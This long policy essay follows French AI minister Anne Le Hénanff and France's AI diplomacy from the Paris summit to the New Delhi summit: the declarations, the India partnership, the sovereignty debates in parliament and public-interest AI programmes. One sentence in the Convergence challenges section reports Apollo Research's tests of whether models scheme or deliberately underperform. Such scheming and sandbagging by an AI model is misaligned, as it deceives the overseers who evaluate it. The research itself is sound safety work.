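# Anne Le Hénanff and France's AI diplomacy between the Paris and New Delhi summits

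## The Paris summit, the Indian partnership and who speaks for France on AI

Anne Le Hénanff is a French politician who became minister delegate for artificial intelligence and digital affairs on 12 October 2025. A minister delegate works under a senior minister, in her case the minister for the economy. She took the post between the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and the AI Impact Summit, which India held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. She therefore inherited promises made in Paris and a partnership with India that others were already running.

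### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Paris and New Delhi were the third and fourth summits in a series that began in Britain. The first, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was capped at 100 people from 30 countries and focused on the risks of the most advanced AI systems. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, a number of AI companies signed safety commitments. France then invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries and dropped the word "safety" from the title. Laura Caroli, in *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, took the new name to signal a change of subject, with "action" meaning the adoption of AI and President Emmanuel Macron wanting to talk about opportunity more than risk.

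Indian ministers present the same history as progress. Jitin Prasada, India's minister of state for electronics and information technology, reviewed the earlier summits at a United Nations event in December 2025. Jayaraman's *India and France Host United Nations Event* reports that he called Bletchley's concern with systemic risk a necessary starting point, said Seoul had added ethics and inclusion, and credited Paris with moving from principles to their application. He said New Delhi would go a step further and should be judged by the lives it improved, not the number of its declarations. India organised the preparation into seven working groups, and one of them, "Safe and Trusted AI", covered safety, which had been the whole subject of the 2023 summit.

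### What the Paris summit produced

The main text from Paris is a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. In the English version, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, the signatories set six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
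- good effects on work and labour markets
- sustainability "for people and the planet"
- international coordination of governance

The practical commitments are fewer. Nine states launched Current AI, a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, meaning AI built or funded to meet social needs such as health, education or climate adaptation, with results others can use. A footnote in the French text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists the founders as Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories on AI and jobs. On governance, they mostly reaffirmed their commitment to United Nations efforts, namely a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent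 international scientific panel. Another footnote restricts the declaration to civilian uses of AI.

Caroli's remark that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents is a little too strong, since the declaration has a paragraph on "Trust and Safety", though there is not much in it. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and said they would keep working on transparency and on the risks AI poses to reliable information. They took on no new obligation to test or limit advanced models. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, had urged countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

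The official list has 60 signatories: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Caroli counts 61 signatories, compared with 29 for Bletchley and 11 for Seoul, which makes this the broadest agreement of the series.

Britain only partly explained why it did not sign the declaration. Twycross (2025), a minister replying to a fellow member of the House of Lords, wrote that the government agreed with much of the text but objected that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. Britain did sign separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle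 of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with.

The United States gave no formal reasons, as the Law Gazette noted. Caroli reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The best public evidence of their reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris, which warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. If both governments meant what they said, they refused for nearly opposite reasons, since the British wanted more on security and governance and the Americans wanted less on governance.

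Macron tried to take a middle position. He told the summit that AI needed rules to move forward, but DW reported that he also favoured cutting red tape. He had an industrial reason to sound welcoming, since France announced €109 billion of investment in AI at the summit, much of it for data centres.

Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who opened the plenary session as co-chair, announced there that India would host the next summit, according to the Embassy of India, Paris (2025). France welcomed this in the two countries' joint statement. The summit declaration does not mention it, though it lists a summit in Kigali, a forum in Thailand, the 2025 World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit among coming events. Some European officials told CSIS that they might ask to end the summits and move the work to existing bodies. The next summit therefore seems to have depended less on the declaration's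 60 signatories than on an understanding between the two co-chairs.

### The India-France Declaration on AI

That understanding had been growing for some time. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, traces the invitation to co-chair to the two countries' wider strategic partnership and to a 2023 memorandum on digital cooperation between the Indian electronics ministry and the French economy ministry. Abhishek Singh of the Indian electronics ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry also chaired the summit's working group on governance together. According to their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group brought together 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society groups over seven months.

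On 12 February 2025, the day after the summit closed, the two governments issued a separate India-France Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. ETV Bharat's *India, France Seek To Ensure Standards Governing AI Use Reflect Democratic Values* (2025) quotes its central promise, that the two states "will seek to ensure that norms and standards governing their use reflect democratic values". The two governments also agreed on the importance of a framework for developing AI in the public interest, one that respects human rights, privacy and intellectual property.

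The fuller account in The Tribune's *India and France seek to ensure AI norms "reflect democratic values"* shows two layers. The first consists of shared principles: AI that does not worsen discrimination or spread disinformation, free and open resources for all countries, support for linguistic and cultural diversity, and no concentration of the technology in a few hands. The second is a list of things to do together. The two countries meant to

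- form industrial partnerships, for instance on electronic components and computing capacity
- develop large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that anyone can reuse and that work in more of their languages
- support academic research on the social consequences of AI
- encourage exchanges among entrepreneurs, researchers and public bodies
- cooperate more closely on child safety online, by linking initiatives that each already supports
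- build common resources in data, data protection, open-source tools and training

Most of this is a statement of intent, and "will seek to ensure" doesn't bind either state to a particular law. The child-safety item still matters because it put the protection of minors on the bilateral agenda a year before New Delhi.

The same visit also produced some firmer arrangements. They include a letter of intent between India's science department and Inria, the French national institute for computer science, to set up a joint centre for the digital sciences, and an agreement to host ten Indian startups in France (Embassy of India, Paris, 2025). The joint statement, published on the website of the Indian prime minister's office, adds an AI "roadmap" and a France-India year of innovation in 2026 (PMIndia, 2025). India also joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI, a French-led group launched in Paris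 with two United Nations agencies (Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*).

### A deputy from Brittany takes the portfolio

Le Hénanff had no public role in any of this. She was then a member of the National Assembly specialising in cybersecurity. Born in 1969, she worked in the private sector before entering local politics in Vannes, in southern Brittany, where she became first deputy mayor with responsibility for digital affairs. She also sat on the Brittany regional council and chaired a cybersecurity programme at the local university, according to Paris Blockchain Week's speaker biography, *Anne Le Hénanff*. In June 2022 she won the first constituency of Morbihan, the département around Vannes, and kept the seat in 2024. She belongs to Horizons, former prime minister Édouard Philippe's centre-right party, which was part of Macron's majority.

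In the Assembly, Le Hénanff joined the defence committee and co-wrote a 2024 report on the challenges of cyber-defence. In a written question in early 2025, she asked the government when it would update its strategic review of cyber-defence and argued that the new version should take account of newer actors such as local authorities. She also worked on bringing the European Union's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity into French law and on the 2024 law to secure and regulate the digital space, where the biography mentions her part on cloud services. Her record concerns network protection and who controls data storage, with little on the behaviour of advanced AI models.

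Clara Chappaz, a former director of the government's startup programme, held the AI and digital portfolio from September 2024 until 5 October 2025, including during the Paris summit. She was first secretary of state and then minister delegate. Her replacement, Naïma Moutchou, who like Le Hénanff belongs to Horizons, had a broader title that included the civil service. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu's government resigned the next day, hours after it had formed. When Lecornu formed a second government on 12 October, Moutchou moved to the overseas territories and Le Hénanff took over AI and digital affairs.

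The decree in the Journal officiel de la République française (2025) places Le Hénanff under the minister for the economy, finance and "industrial, energy and digital sovereignty". The choice of senior ministry has caused arguments before. When Chappaz was first placed under the ministry of higher education, a deputy complained in a written question recorded by the Assemblée nationale that this drastically narrowed what she could do, and that putting AI first in her title risked neglecting the rest of digital policy. The economy ministry gives the post more weight with industry, but it also ties the holder to domestic investment and regulation, and much of France's AI diplomacy happens elsewhere.

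### Four people with a claim to speak

President Macron is France's main voice on AI. He decided to hold the Paris summit, co-chaired it with Modi and signed France up to the Indian partnership. His special envoy, Anne Bouverot, is a former director general of the GSMA, the mobile operators' association. Her original task was to organise the Paris summit. Days before it opened, she told the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee that it aimed to make AI concrete through examples from health, industry, climate and education, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI, and to reach a consensus on AI's inclusive development (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). She kept the envoy's title after the summit. She also co-chairs the Conseil de l’intelligence artificielle et du numérique, which advises the government, so she has a role in domestic policy too.

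The ambassador for digital affairs and AI belongs to the foreign ministry. Verdier had held the post since 2018. ActuIA's *Clara Chappaz* reports that a decree of 10 December 2025 gave it to Chappaz, two months after she had left the government. Her speaker biography, in Paris Blockchain Week's *Clara Chappaz*, distinguishes between her two jobs. As minister she made domestic policy through regulation, funding and legislation. As ambassador she leads France's positions in the G7, the G20, the United Nations and the OECD, represents the country at technology summits, including the Indian one, and reports to the foreign minister.

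On that description, Le Hénanff is responsible for the work Chappaz left behind. For example, on 30 January 2026 she called a meeting at Bercy, the seat of the economy ministry, for the companies behind the data-centre projects announced in Paris. The Ministère de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026) presents the meeting as a follow-up to the summit almost a year later. But the two roles overlap, because other governments send their digital ministers to meetings and expect to meet a French minister there, and France's G7 presidency in 2026 includes such meetings.

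### Who prepared New Delhi

In the autumn of 2025, Bouverot usually represented France in its AI talks with India. She was in New Delhi on 6 November, less than four weeks after Le Hénanff took office, and gave an interview to the Indian news agency ANI. In The Tribune's *India shows "same spirit" of finding balance between innovation, regulation in AI* (2025), she says that France is still looking for the right balance between innovation and regulation, and adds, "Nobody gives lessons to anyone." The remark was tactful, since France belongs to the European Union, whose AI Act sets duties according to risk, and India has no equivalent. She wanted to protect personal data, citizens, children and workers. She also promised that Macron would bring companies and startups in February.

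More of the interview appears in Lokmat Times' *2026 will be year of French-Indian innovation* (2025). Bouverot said she was looking for uses of AI in agriculture, commerce, education and healthcare. She argued for cultural diversity by saying that an AI system asked for a picture of a wedding will produce a woman in white and a man in a black suit. She wanted France and India to work together on AI that is closer to their own needs and cultures. She was presenting the Paris agenda of access, languages and public benefit in terms likely to appeal to an Indian audience.

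On the same trip she co-chaired the third India-France AI Policy Roundtable, at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, with Amit Shukla, who heads cyber diplomacy at the Indian foreign ministry. IndBiz's *India-France hold third AI policy roundtable ahead of AI Impact Summit 2026* (2025) describes it as a "Track 1.5" dialogue, meaning one that mixes officials with outsiders, who here included the companies Atos, Sopra Steria and Infosys. Participants discussed computing capacity, industrial partnerships, research exchange and responsible governance, and the organisers intended the results to inform the summit. The French officials in the IndBiz account came from the foreign ministry, the embassy and the consulate, and it mentions nobody from the economy ministry.

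On 16 December, six days after the decree gave her a new title, Chappaz spoke at the United Nations event where Prasada gave his history of the summits. She said France was co-chairing the working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency, so its named role in the summit preparations was outside the group on safe and trusted AI. Bouverot spoke again in January, by video link, at a discussion of AI governance that the French embassy in New Delhi hosted with the Dutch embassy and the digital-rights group Access Now. NewsX reports that she said the two summits were connected by a broader multilateral conversation about AI's challenges and opportunities, and that the deputy digital ambassador, Arthur Barichard, warned about market concentration.

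Le Hénanff appears briefly in the Indian record of these months. The Embassy of India, Paris, notes in its *Bilateral Brief February 2026* (2026) that Prasada came to Paris in January 2026 for a pre-summit event and met her there as his counterpart.

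## Global governance and digital sovereignty, from the January 2026 hearing to the summit

On 13 January 2026, about five weeks before the New Delhi summit, Le Hénanff first appeared as minister before the National Assembly's economic affairs committee. The record of the hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 41* (2026), describes her policy at that point in detail but contains very little about India.

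She arranged her policy under four "pillars":

- control of the country's digital foundations, meaning telecoms networks, data centres, computing capacity and cloud services
- European products and companies that can compete worldwide
- a digital space that the state secures and regulates
- the rights and trust of users

Digital sovereignty connects them. Le Hénanff told the committee that control means choosing technology, certifying it, securing it and steering its use, not producing everything alone. Most of the objections she met that afternoon were about whether France satisfied even this modest definition.

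### Five sentences on the Indian summit

Le Hénanff spoke briefly about the New Delhi summit at the end of her opening statement, just after discussing France's G7 presidency. She said France was preparing the summit as a continuation of the one in Paris, and that the whole government was working on it with civil society groups, entrepreneurs and researchers. She wanted the G7 meetings and the summit to be "moments of convergence" with concrete results. She said such meetings matter because digital regulation can be fully effective only at international level, and France otherwise faces constant evasion of its rules.

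The argument is sound but incomplete. A company that dislikes one country's rules can often serve the same users from another, but she didn't name a rule that other states should adopt, a body that should enforce it, or a result by which to judge the New Delhi summit. She also didn't mention the previous year's India-France Declaration or the working group France was co-chairing.

No deputy asked her about India either. They asked about rural fibre connections, the closure of old mobile networks, cyberattacks on public bodies and American cloud companies. This was an economic committee, and Bouverot and Chappaz handled most of France's AI diplomacy, so the short passage does not prove that she was indifferent. Still, the one specific international proposal on AI that she described was to her G7 counterparts. She had suggested that they work on the sustainability of AI, which had been a theme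 of the Paris summit.

### The money and the data centres

Stéphane Travert, the committee's chairman, began by comparing funding. He said that the United States spends several billion dollars of federal money a year on civilian AI research, and that China spends tens of billions through the state and related bodies. France, he said, had mobilised €2.5 billion of public money since 2018. He asked whether the French and European strategies were credible.

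Le Hénanff called the comparison "a little delicate", because Europe was trying to develop AI that matched its own values and the two larger powers were not offering that. She added that the state had started the effort but could not pay for everything, so the private sector had to do its share. Her point about values doesn't really answer the question, because an AI system that reflects European values still needs chips, electricity and researchers, which cost about the same whatever values it reflects.

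For the private share, she relied on the €109 billion of investment announced at the Paris summit, all of which she attributed to data centres. She said that 75% of the twelve main projects, or nine, had already secured their sites in France. This was early progress after eleven months, and she gave no figure for money spent or computing capacity in service.

She expected the projects to go ahead partly because France has plentiful low-carbon electricity, which she said was attracting new investors every week. Data centres already used 2.5% of the country's electricity, and she expected that share to double fairly soon.

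### European preference

Her other main instrument was public purchasing. Under a European preference, public bodies would favour European suppliers when buying digital services. Travert noted that public purchasing amounts to 15% of the European Union's GDP, while administrations still run many of their digital services on products from outside Europe.

A European preference needs a definition of "European". France and Germany had agreed to work on one at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, and Le Hénanff wanted it ready for the 2026 revision of the EU's procurement directives. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2026) records that on 20 May she testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence that the criteria under discussion included the location of a company's head office, of the data it hosts and of the staff who run the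 service.

Policy moved faster at home. A government circular of 5 February 2026 set out when the state should build its own digital tools and when it should buy them. Le Hénanff had summed up the approach in January by asking why the state should itself produce what already exists on the market. She and her colleague David Amiel had also launched a programme to bring products from the French AI company Mistral into the ministries. On 26 January she opened an observatory to measure France's dependence on particular technologies, by sector and use, and gave the task to the Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan, the government's planning agency.

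The difficulty with any definition came up at once. Aurélien Lopez-Liguori of the far-right National Rally raised the case of S3NS, a cloud service that the French defence company Thales developed with Google. It had just received SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's label for services that may hold sensitive data. He asked whether it was normal for a Franco-American product to gain access to the state's most secure contracts. Le Hénanff replied that Thales owns 95% of S3NS and that there was no cause for concern about security or sovereignty. S3NS would probably meet the Berlin criteria too, since they concern where a company is based and who works there more than whose technology it uses.

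### The deputies' objections

Karim Benbrahim, a Socialist, thought the whole programme was too small. He said France had built strong industries in transport, energy and aerospace in the twentieth century, then missed telecoms and the internet, and was now in danger of missing AI. He had heard nothing in Le Hénanff's opening statement that would really change matters, and he asked what structural decision the government was ready to take. She answered that France was behind in some fields, such as cloud services, but very well placed in AI and quantum computing, where it has companies that others envy. She didn't name a decision, but promised to answer the rest in writing.

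Cyrielle Chatelain, an Ecologist, raised a case from her constituency in Isère, in the south-east. A French entrepreneur who had earlier sold infrastructure to an American company was planning data centres there with Emirati money, and she asked how that would strengthen French sovereignty. Le Hénanff told her not to confuse investors with operators. She said sovereignty depends on the technology inside the machine, which in this case was French and subject to the EU's data protection regulation.

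Chatelain later offered a correction, saying that the French firm had bought the land but that the Emiratis were paying for the machines, under an agreement reached at the Paris summit, and would therefore own them. Le Hénanff did not dispute who would own the machines. She said that France had nothing against foreign investors, that customers should know the conditions under which a centre holds their data, and that SecNumCloud protects sensitive data.

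Her answers about S3NS and Isère are hard to reconcile. She defended S3NS on the basis of its ownership, although it was developed jointly with Google, and she defended the Isère project on the basis of its technology, although the machines would be Emirati-owned. Each test is reasonable, but a government that can switch between them can count nearly any project as sovereign.

Nicolas Bonnet, another Ecologist, argued that a data centre's location does not determine who controls the data inside it, which seems to me the strongest legal point of the afternoon.

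When French people use services from the American technology giants, those companies control the data and American law applies to it, even if the servers are in France. Bonnet suggested turning to free software. Le Hénanff replied that American investment in data centres did not trouble her, and that talk of massive American investment in French ones was disinformation. Chatelain pointed out that this was the second time she had answered a question about investment that nobody had asked. The relevant part of Le Hénanff's reply was again SecNumCloud, which shields sensitive data from foreign law. It helps a ministry or hospital that chooses a certified service, but does little for the ordinary users Bonnet had in mind.

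René Pilato, of the left-wing France Unbowed, argued that if France gave up chips from the American company Nvidia to escape President Trump's moods, it would have to turn to China's Huawei and would still be dependent. He asked whether Europe really intended to control the whole supply chain, from rare earths to components. Le Hénanff replied that she would be lying if she claimed France could guarantee its independence across the whole sector. The aim, she said, was to limit dependence at each link and, where that was impossible, to protect networks and data. This was her most convincing answer of the day, though it weakens what she told Chatelain about French technology inside the machines.

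### Simpler rules at home, common rules abroad

Chatelain had also asked about the "digital omnibus", a European Commission package of two proposed regulations, one to amend the AI Act and the other the rules on data protection and other digital matters. She feared it would weaken the protection of personal data. Le Hénanff defended it in a single sentence as a simplification that would help European companies compete with the American giants. In May she welcomed the end of negotiations on the AI proposal, which postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. She was more careful by then about the data proposal, and spoke of a balance between simplification and protection.

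A minister can consistently call for international rules while loosening European ones, but she also needs to propose what other countries should adopt, and Le Hénanff didn't do so in January. If rules work fully only when everyone has them, a rule that binds Europe alone puts European companies at a disadvantage and achieves less than it should. It could then make sense to ease the rule until others adopt something similar. Without a proposal for what they should adopt, however, Europe gives up part of its own rule and gets nothing in exchange. Other governments may also wonder why they should accept duties that the EU is postponing for its own companies.

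Le Hénanff wanted lighter duties for companies that build or use AI, but heavier ones for large platforms. At the same hearing she praised the European Commission's €120 million fine on the social network X, asked for stronger powers to investigate and punish, and described a bill to keep children under fifteen off social media. The remark about evasion came soon after the passage on platforms, so it was probably about them.

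Autonomy fits fairly well with international rules, because a state that depends on a foreign supplier will hesitate to punish that supplier for breaking them. It fits less well with France's Indian partnership. A preference based on where a company has its head office would exclude Indian suppliers as readily as American ones, although the two governments had promised each other industrial partnerships in AI. Le Hénanff did not discuss this at the January hearing, and nobody asked her to.

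### Macron's speech in New Delhi

Macron addressed the summit on 19 February. He rejected the idea that Europe focuses only on regulation, described Europe as a safe place for innovation and investment, and said France wanted to keep shaping the rules with allies such as India.

The difference between Macron's speech and Le Hénanff's hearing partly reflects their audiences, but some of it is substantive. Le Hénanff had treated India as the host of the next meeting, while Macron treated it as a partner in writing rules. They also gave different accounts of what European rules do for business. She defended the omnibus as a way to lighten the burden of rules so that companies could compete, whereas he presented safety as one of Europe's attractions. If Macron is right, postponing the high-risk rules has a commercial cost as well as a benefit, and neither explained how to weigh the two.

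### The American cut-off in June

Speaking about regulation and European action, Le Hénanff told the May inquiry that she met more countries every day that shared French concerns and wanted to promote a "third way". She warned that France's dependencies would not disappear in months or even a few years. In early June, in an answer reproduced in the Assemblée nationale's *G7 numérique*, she described a data centre as a set of layers and said that France must be autonomous in as many of them as possible. She counted on foreign investors to help.

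The warning soon proved apt. Citing national security, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners' access to its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not comply, so it suspended both models on 12 June, according to franceinfo's *Anthropic suspend son IA la plus puissante, sous contrainte du gouvernement américain* (2026).

Three days later, Le Hénanff said in an interview with the radio station RTL, *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026), that AI "is not the Far West" because Europe had set up a framework to control it and cared about both innovation and protection. She also argued that the suspension would let Europe reduce its technological dependencies.

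It gave Europe a reason to do so, but the European framework had no bearing on the problem, since the decision came from Washington and concerned an American product. The episode also exposed a gap in her January defence of sovereignty. She had relied on keeping French data in France and out of reach of foreign law, but a French company could have done both and still lost access to the model it was using.

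The French AI and Digital Council, which Bouverot co-chairs, took a graver view. In *Dependence Day* (2026), the council called the cut-off a significant step towards making such interruptions normal and thought it unwise to play it down. The journalist Szczepanski (2026), in *Fable 5*, was harsher about Europe itself. In her view, it had plenty of strategies, plans and rhetoric but lacked the technological results that would free it from decisions made elsewhere.

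In response, Prime Minister Lecornu released a further €655 million for AI on 16 June, as Public Sénat's *IA* (2026) reports. That is about a quarter of the €2.5 billion that France had committed since 2018. Roland Lescure, the economy minister and Le Hénanff's senior, told the Assembly that the domestic intelligence service would replace the American company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision. Lopez-Liguori had complained about the Palantir contract in January. Lescure also took up the "third way", which in the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne* means intelligent regulation, between no rules and badly considered ones.

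Washington lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after the suspension, according to RTL's *Fin du bras de fer avec la Maison Blanche* (2026). The French effort continued, and on 10 September Le Hénanff and Amiel signed a pact with the French software industry to speed up the state's use of sovereign products. Numerique.gouv.fr's *Pacte Numérique et IA* describes the government's commitment as a closer dialogue with the industry.

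### The "third way" before the Senate

On 4 November Le Hénanff appeared before the Senate's economic affairs committee and defended a French "third way" in AI. Public Sénat's *Sécurité, emploi* (2026) summarises it as sustainable, inclusive and sovereign, and as a refusal to depend on Chinese or American models. She again argued for a European preference backed by public purchasing, and answered senators' worries about the environmental footprint of data centres, regional inequality and cyberattacks.

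The first two adjectives come from the title of the Paris declaration. The third, which is not in that title, changes the meaning of the phrase. In May the "third way" was an approach that a growing number of countries wanted to promote, and in June Lescure used the term for a style of regulation. By November it described where France should get its technology. A country such as India could easily join the first version, but its place in the last is less clear because that version rests on buying European.

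Critics doubted that the policy was producing much. In October, a year after Le Hénanff became minister, Messéant (2026) questioned the point of her post in *Mais à quoi donc sert un ministre chargé de l'IA*. She had asked Mistral's chatbot what her team had achieved for France, and its answer included 600 volunteer AI "ambassadors" and 35,000 businesses that had heard about the technology. She had already cited the 600 ambassadors in January. Both numbers measure how many people the government has reached, not whether France depends less on foreign suppliers.

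Politicians from different parties also complained about dependence. In January Lopez-Liguori had warned that France was becoming an American "digital colony", and Pilato had spoken of lords and vassals. Poussart (2026) reports in *Data centers* that in December Christophe Gomart, a member of the European Parliament for the centre-right Republicans, applied the colonial comparison to the whole of Europe in a debate on data centres. American multinationals run most of the centres under debate.

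## Public-interest AI and the Convergence challenges

Abroad, the "third way" that French ministers defended at home concerned AI that companies have little reason to build. *From Safety to Impact* (Ranjan, Bhandari and Bhatt, 2026) credits the Paris summit with broadening the summit series to cover the public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure.

In her New Delhi keynote on 20 February 2026, Bouverot gave a working definition of public-interest AI that covers open datasets, open-source tools and "whatever will not be funded by VCs and private funders" (transcript in Digital Watch, *Building Trusted AI at Scale*, 2026). This definition depends on who would otherwise pay. She also praised an application at a Delhi hospital that analyses a recorded cough for early signs of tuberculosis. A hospital might buy such a product, but a collection of recordings in a language whose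 speakers are few and poor has no obvious buyer, however useful it would be.

The idea got less attention in Paris than its place on the programme suggested. The AI Now Institute (2026), an American research group critical of large technology companies, complained that the coverage people remembered was of Macron boasting about French champions in the AI race.

### Current AI's slow start

The idea's main product was Current AI, the foundation that France and eight other states launched at the summit. Fortune (2025) described its purpose as making grants for "public goods" in AI. Its launch statement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), announced $400 million from the French and other governments, charitable foundations, and companies including Google and Salesforce. The partners hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to the MacArthur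 Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI*.

The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* reports that commitments stood at just over $400 million by July 2026, including €100 million from France. After seventeen months, the foundation had hardly moved towards its target. It had made its first grants only in June, giving $3.2 million, less than 1% of the commitments, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages and offline tools that keep Indigenous data inside the Amazon territory it comes from.

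The delay is partly because the chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, joined only in January 2026. The foundation also does more than make grants. In July it released Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations built in seven weeks, and it has an agreement with the Japanese company Sakana AI to build shared open tools for Japanese and for communities that the big models don't serve well.

When asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, Bdeir replied, "Scale is not always the measure." That is a fair answer for a project to record one endangered language, but it is less convincing for a foundation that wants to offer everyone a free public alternative to commercial AI, because running a chatbot for many people costs money every day.

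### A translation device in New Delhi

Current AI's contribution to the New Delhi summit was a handheld device that works without an internet connection in 22 Indian languages. It built the prototype in about six weeks with Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology programme. Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026) records the demonstration, in which an engineer described an application for people with impaired vision:

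1. The user presses a button and asks a question aloud, and a speech-recognition model turns it into text.
2. A translation model puts the text into English.
3. A large language model works out an answer from the question and a photograph of the surroundings.
4. The translation model puts the answer back into the user's language.
5. A speech model reads it out.

The device answered a question in Hindi and correctly named, in English, three brands of chocolate bar on the table. Bhashini's engineers had compressed the models to fit on it, and said this did not reduce accuracy.

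This helps people with poor connections, or with private questions they would rather not send to a company's servers. But it only partly achieves the cultural diversity that Bouverot had talked about in November, because the language model still works in English. A speaker at the same session described a young woman labelling images in Jharkhand, in eastern India, who knew from local tradition that a certain insect was good for plants and not a pest. Translation alone wouldn't give a model that knowledge. Somebody has to collect it, which is slower, and the African language grants are meant to support that work.

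The partners released the design for others to build on and announced a competition for new uses, to which Bhashini committed $110,000, according to Digital Watch's summary.

### The first 35 challenges

Le Hénanff's own part in this strand was in a different programme, the "Défis Convergence IA" (AI Convergence challenges). In each challenge, often a hackathon, teams compete to build something that addresses a set problem in a few days or weeks. The programme belongs to France 2030, a €54 billion public investment plan that the General Secretariat for Investment runs for the prime minister. Bruno Bonnell, who heads the secretariat, and Bouverot presented the first 35 challenges in December 2024, according to the French government's *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2024). Le Hénanff helped to launch the second season more than a year later.

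The French government's announcement of that second season, *France 2030 : lancement de la saison 2 des défis convergence IA* (2026), calls the first a resounding success. It reports more than 600 teams in about ten countries and asserts that the international community solved all 35 challenges.

The evidence for this is weak. The French government published the results at the Paris summit in *France 2030* (2025), which includes a table of all 35 challenges that marks seven as still under way or not yet started. These seven include an OECD contest on trust in AI-generated information and a search for ways to detect glioblastoma, a brain cancer. Yet the same document reports "35 real-world AI applications deployed globally". The seven may have finished later in 2025, but the 2026 announcement doesn't show that they did.

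"Solved" also covers very different results. The firm Yinovise could digitise nineteenth-century handwritten scores with just over 70% accuracy. Researchers in Toulouse set out to reduce the false statements that chatbots make, but mainly reported a list of what language models do badly. A system for detecting oxygen deprivation in newborns reached 98% accuracy on brain recordings from 169 babies. The government concluded that it could save a thousand infants a year in Europe, which is a large claim to base on so few recordings.

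Other results are more solid. A group led by the AI company Hugging Face published a ranking of over 200 models by energy use. Apollo Research, a British safety organisation, built six tests of whether advanced models will scheme, for instance by underperforming on purpose. It found that OpenAI's o1 could reason about manipulation when its instructions and surroundings encouraged it. In India, the group CivicDataLab reported that its flood-risk platform had helped Assam direct 95% of relief funds to the most vulnerable districts. The organisation ArtPark reported that a mobile tool for detecting oral cancer had been used with 16,000 patients in eight cities.

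The programme may not have caused much of this. Only two months passed between the selection and the results, and CivicDataLab's platform was by then operating in several Indian states. The second season's rules explicitly allow organisers to enter challenges they have already launched, and the results of those challenges can also receive the label. The programme seems to have found and publicised good work more than it produced it. It also interpreted the public interest broadly, since the 35 included refuelling a French nuclear reactor and making rare sugars.

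### The second season

Le Hénanff launched the new season on 19 February 2026, the day of Macron's speech in New Delhi, with labour minister Jean-Pierre Farandou, foreign trade minister Nicolas Forissier and Bonnell. In their joint text, the ministers say that AI should be a means of cooperation and shared prosperity, not of domination, but the text includes no separate remarks by Le Hénanff.

Applications opened on 20 February and closed on 10 April, and a committee was to choose among them on 22 April. The challenges were to begin in May, and the first results were due on 17 June at VivaTech, the Paris technology fair. The government planned six hackathons during the year with the French development agency, two of them international. It kept the first season's five themes, including health, education and climate, and added fairer AI supply chains, decent work and new skills.

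A proposal had to meet at least one of several criteria: a well-planned process, willingness to take risks, a large effect on society, or the ability to bring many participants together. International challenges also had to involve people or data from several countries, and the jury would pay particular attention to fairness in the AI value chain. Winners would receive an official label, publicity at AI summits, introductions, and help putting their solutions into practice. The rules contain no promise of money, whereas the first season had offered over €1 million in cash prizes.

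Three challenges came to light on 13 May in Nairobi, after a Franco-African summit there. The French government's *Le secrétariat général pour l’investissement soutient l’émergence d’une 3e voie pour l’IA* (2026) describes them:

- a hackathon with Kenya's Data Labelling Association and Yale University to map the workers behind the most widely used models, and to try out ways of marking each task so that its author can be paid more fairly
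- a project by the association Embedded France on "TinyML", meaning AI small enough to run on sensors and cheap phones, with a glossary, quizzes and workshops for students
- a pilot with the Kenyan company Qhala and the French startup network in Nairobi to turn prototypes into businesses

The third challenge is awkward because the government deplores Africa's dependence on foreign AI models, which it says leave out 88% of local languages, yet offers a French supplier of models as a partner. The pilot is to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the dependence would be less severe. A Kenyan company with its own copy would not lose access overnight, the way foreign users lost access to Anthropic's models a month later.

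The Nairobi announcement still invited proposals a month after the published deadline. No full list of the selected challenges appears to be public, nor any account of what they produced. Le Hénanff presented winners at VivaTech on 18 June, but according to the French government, they came from "Pionniers de l'IA", a separate France 2030 programme.

### How to share the value of a model

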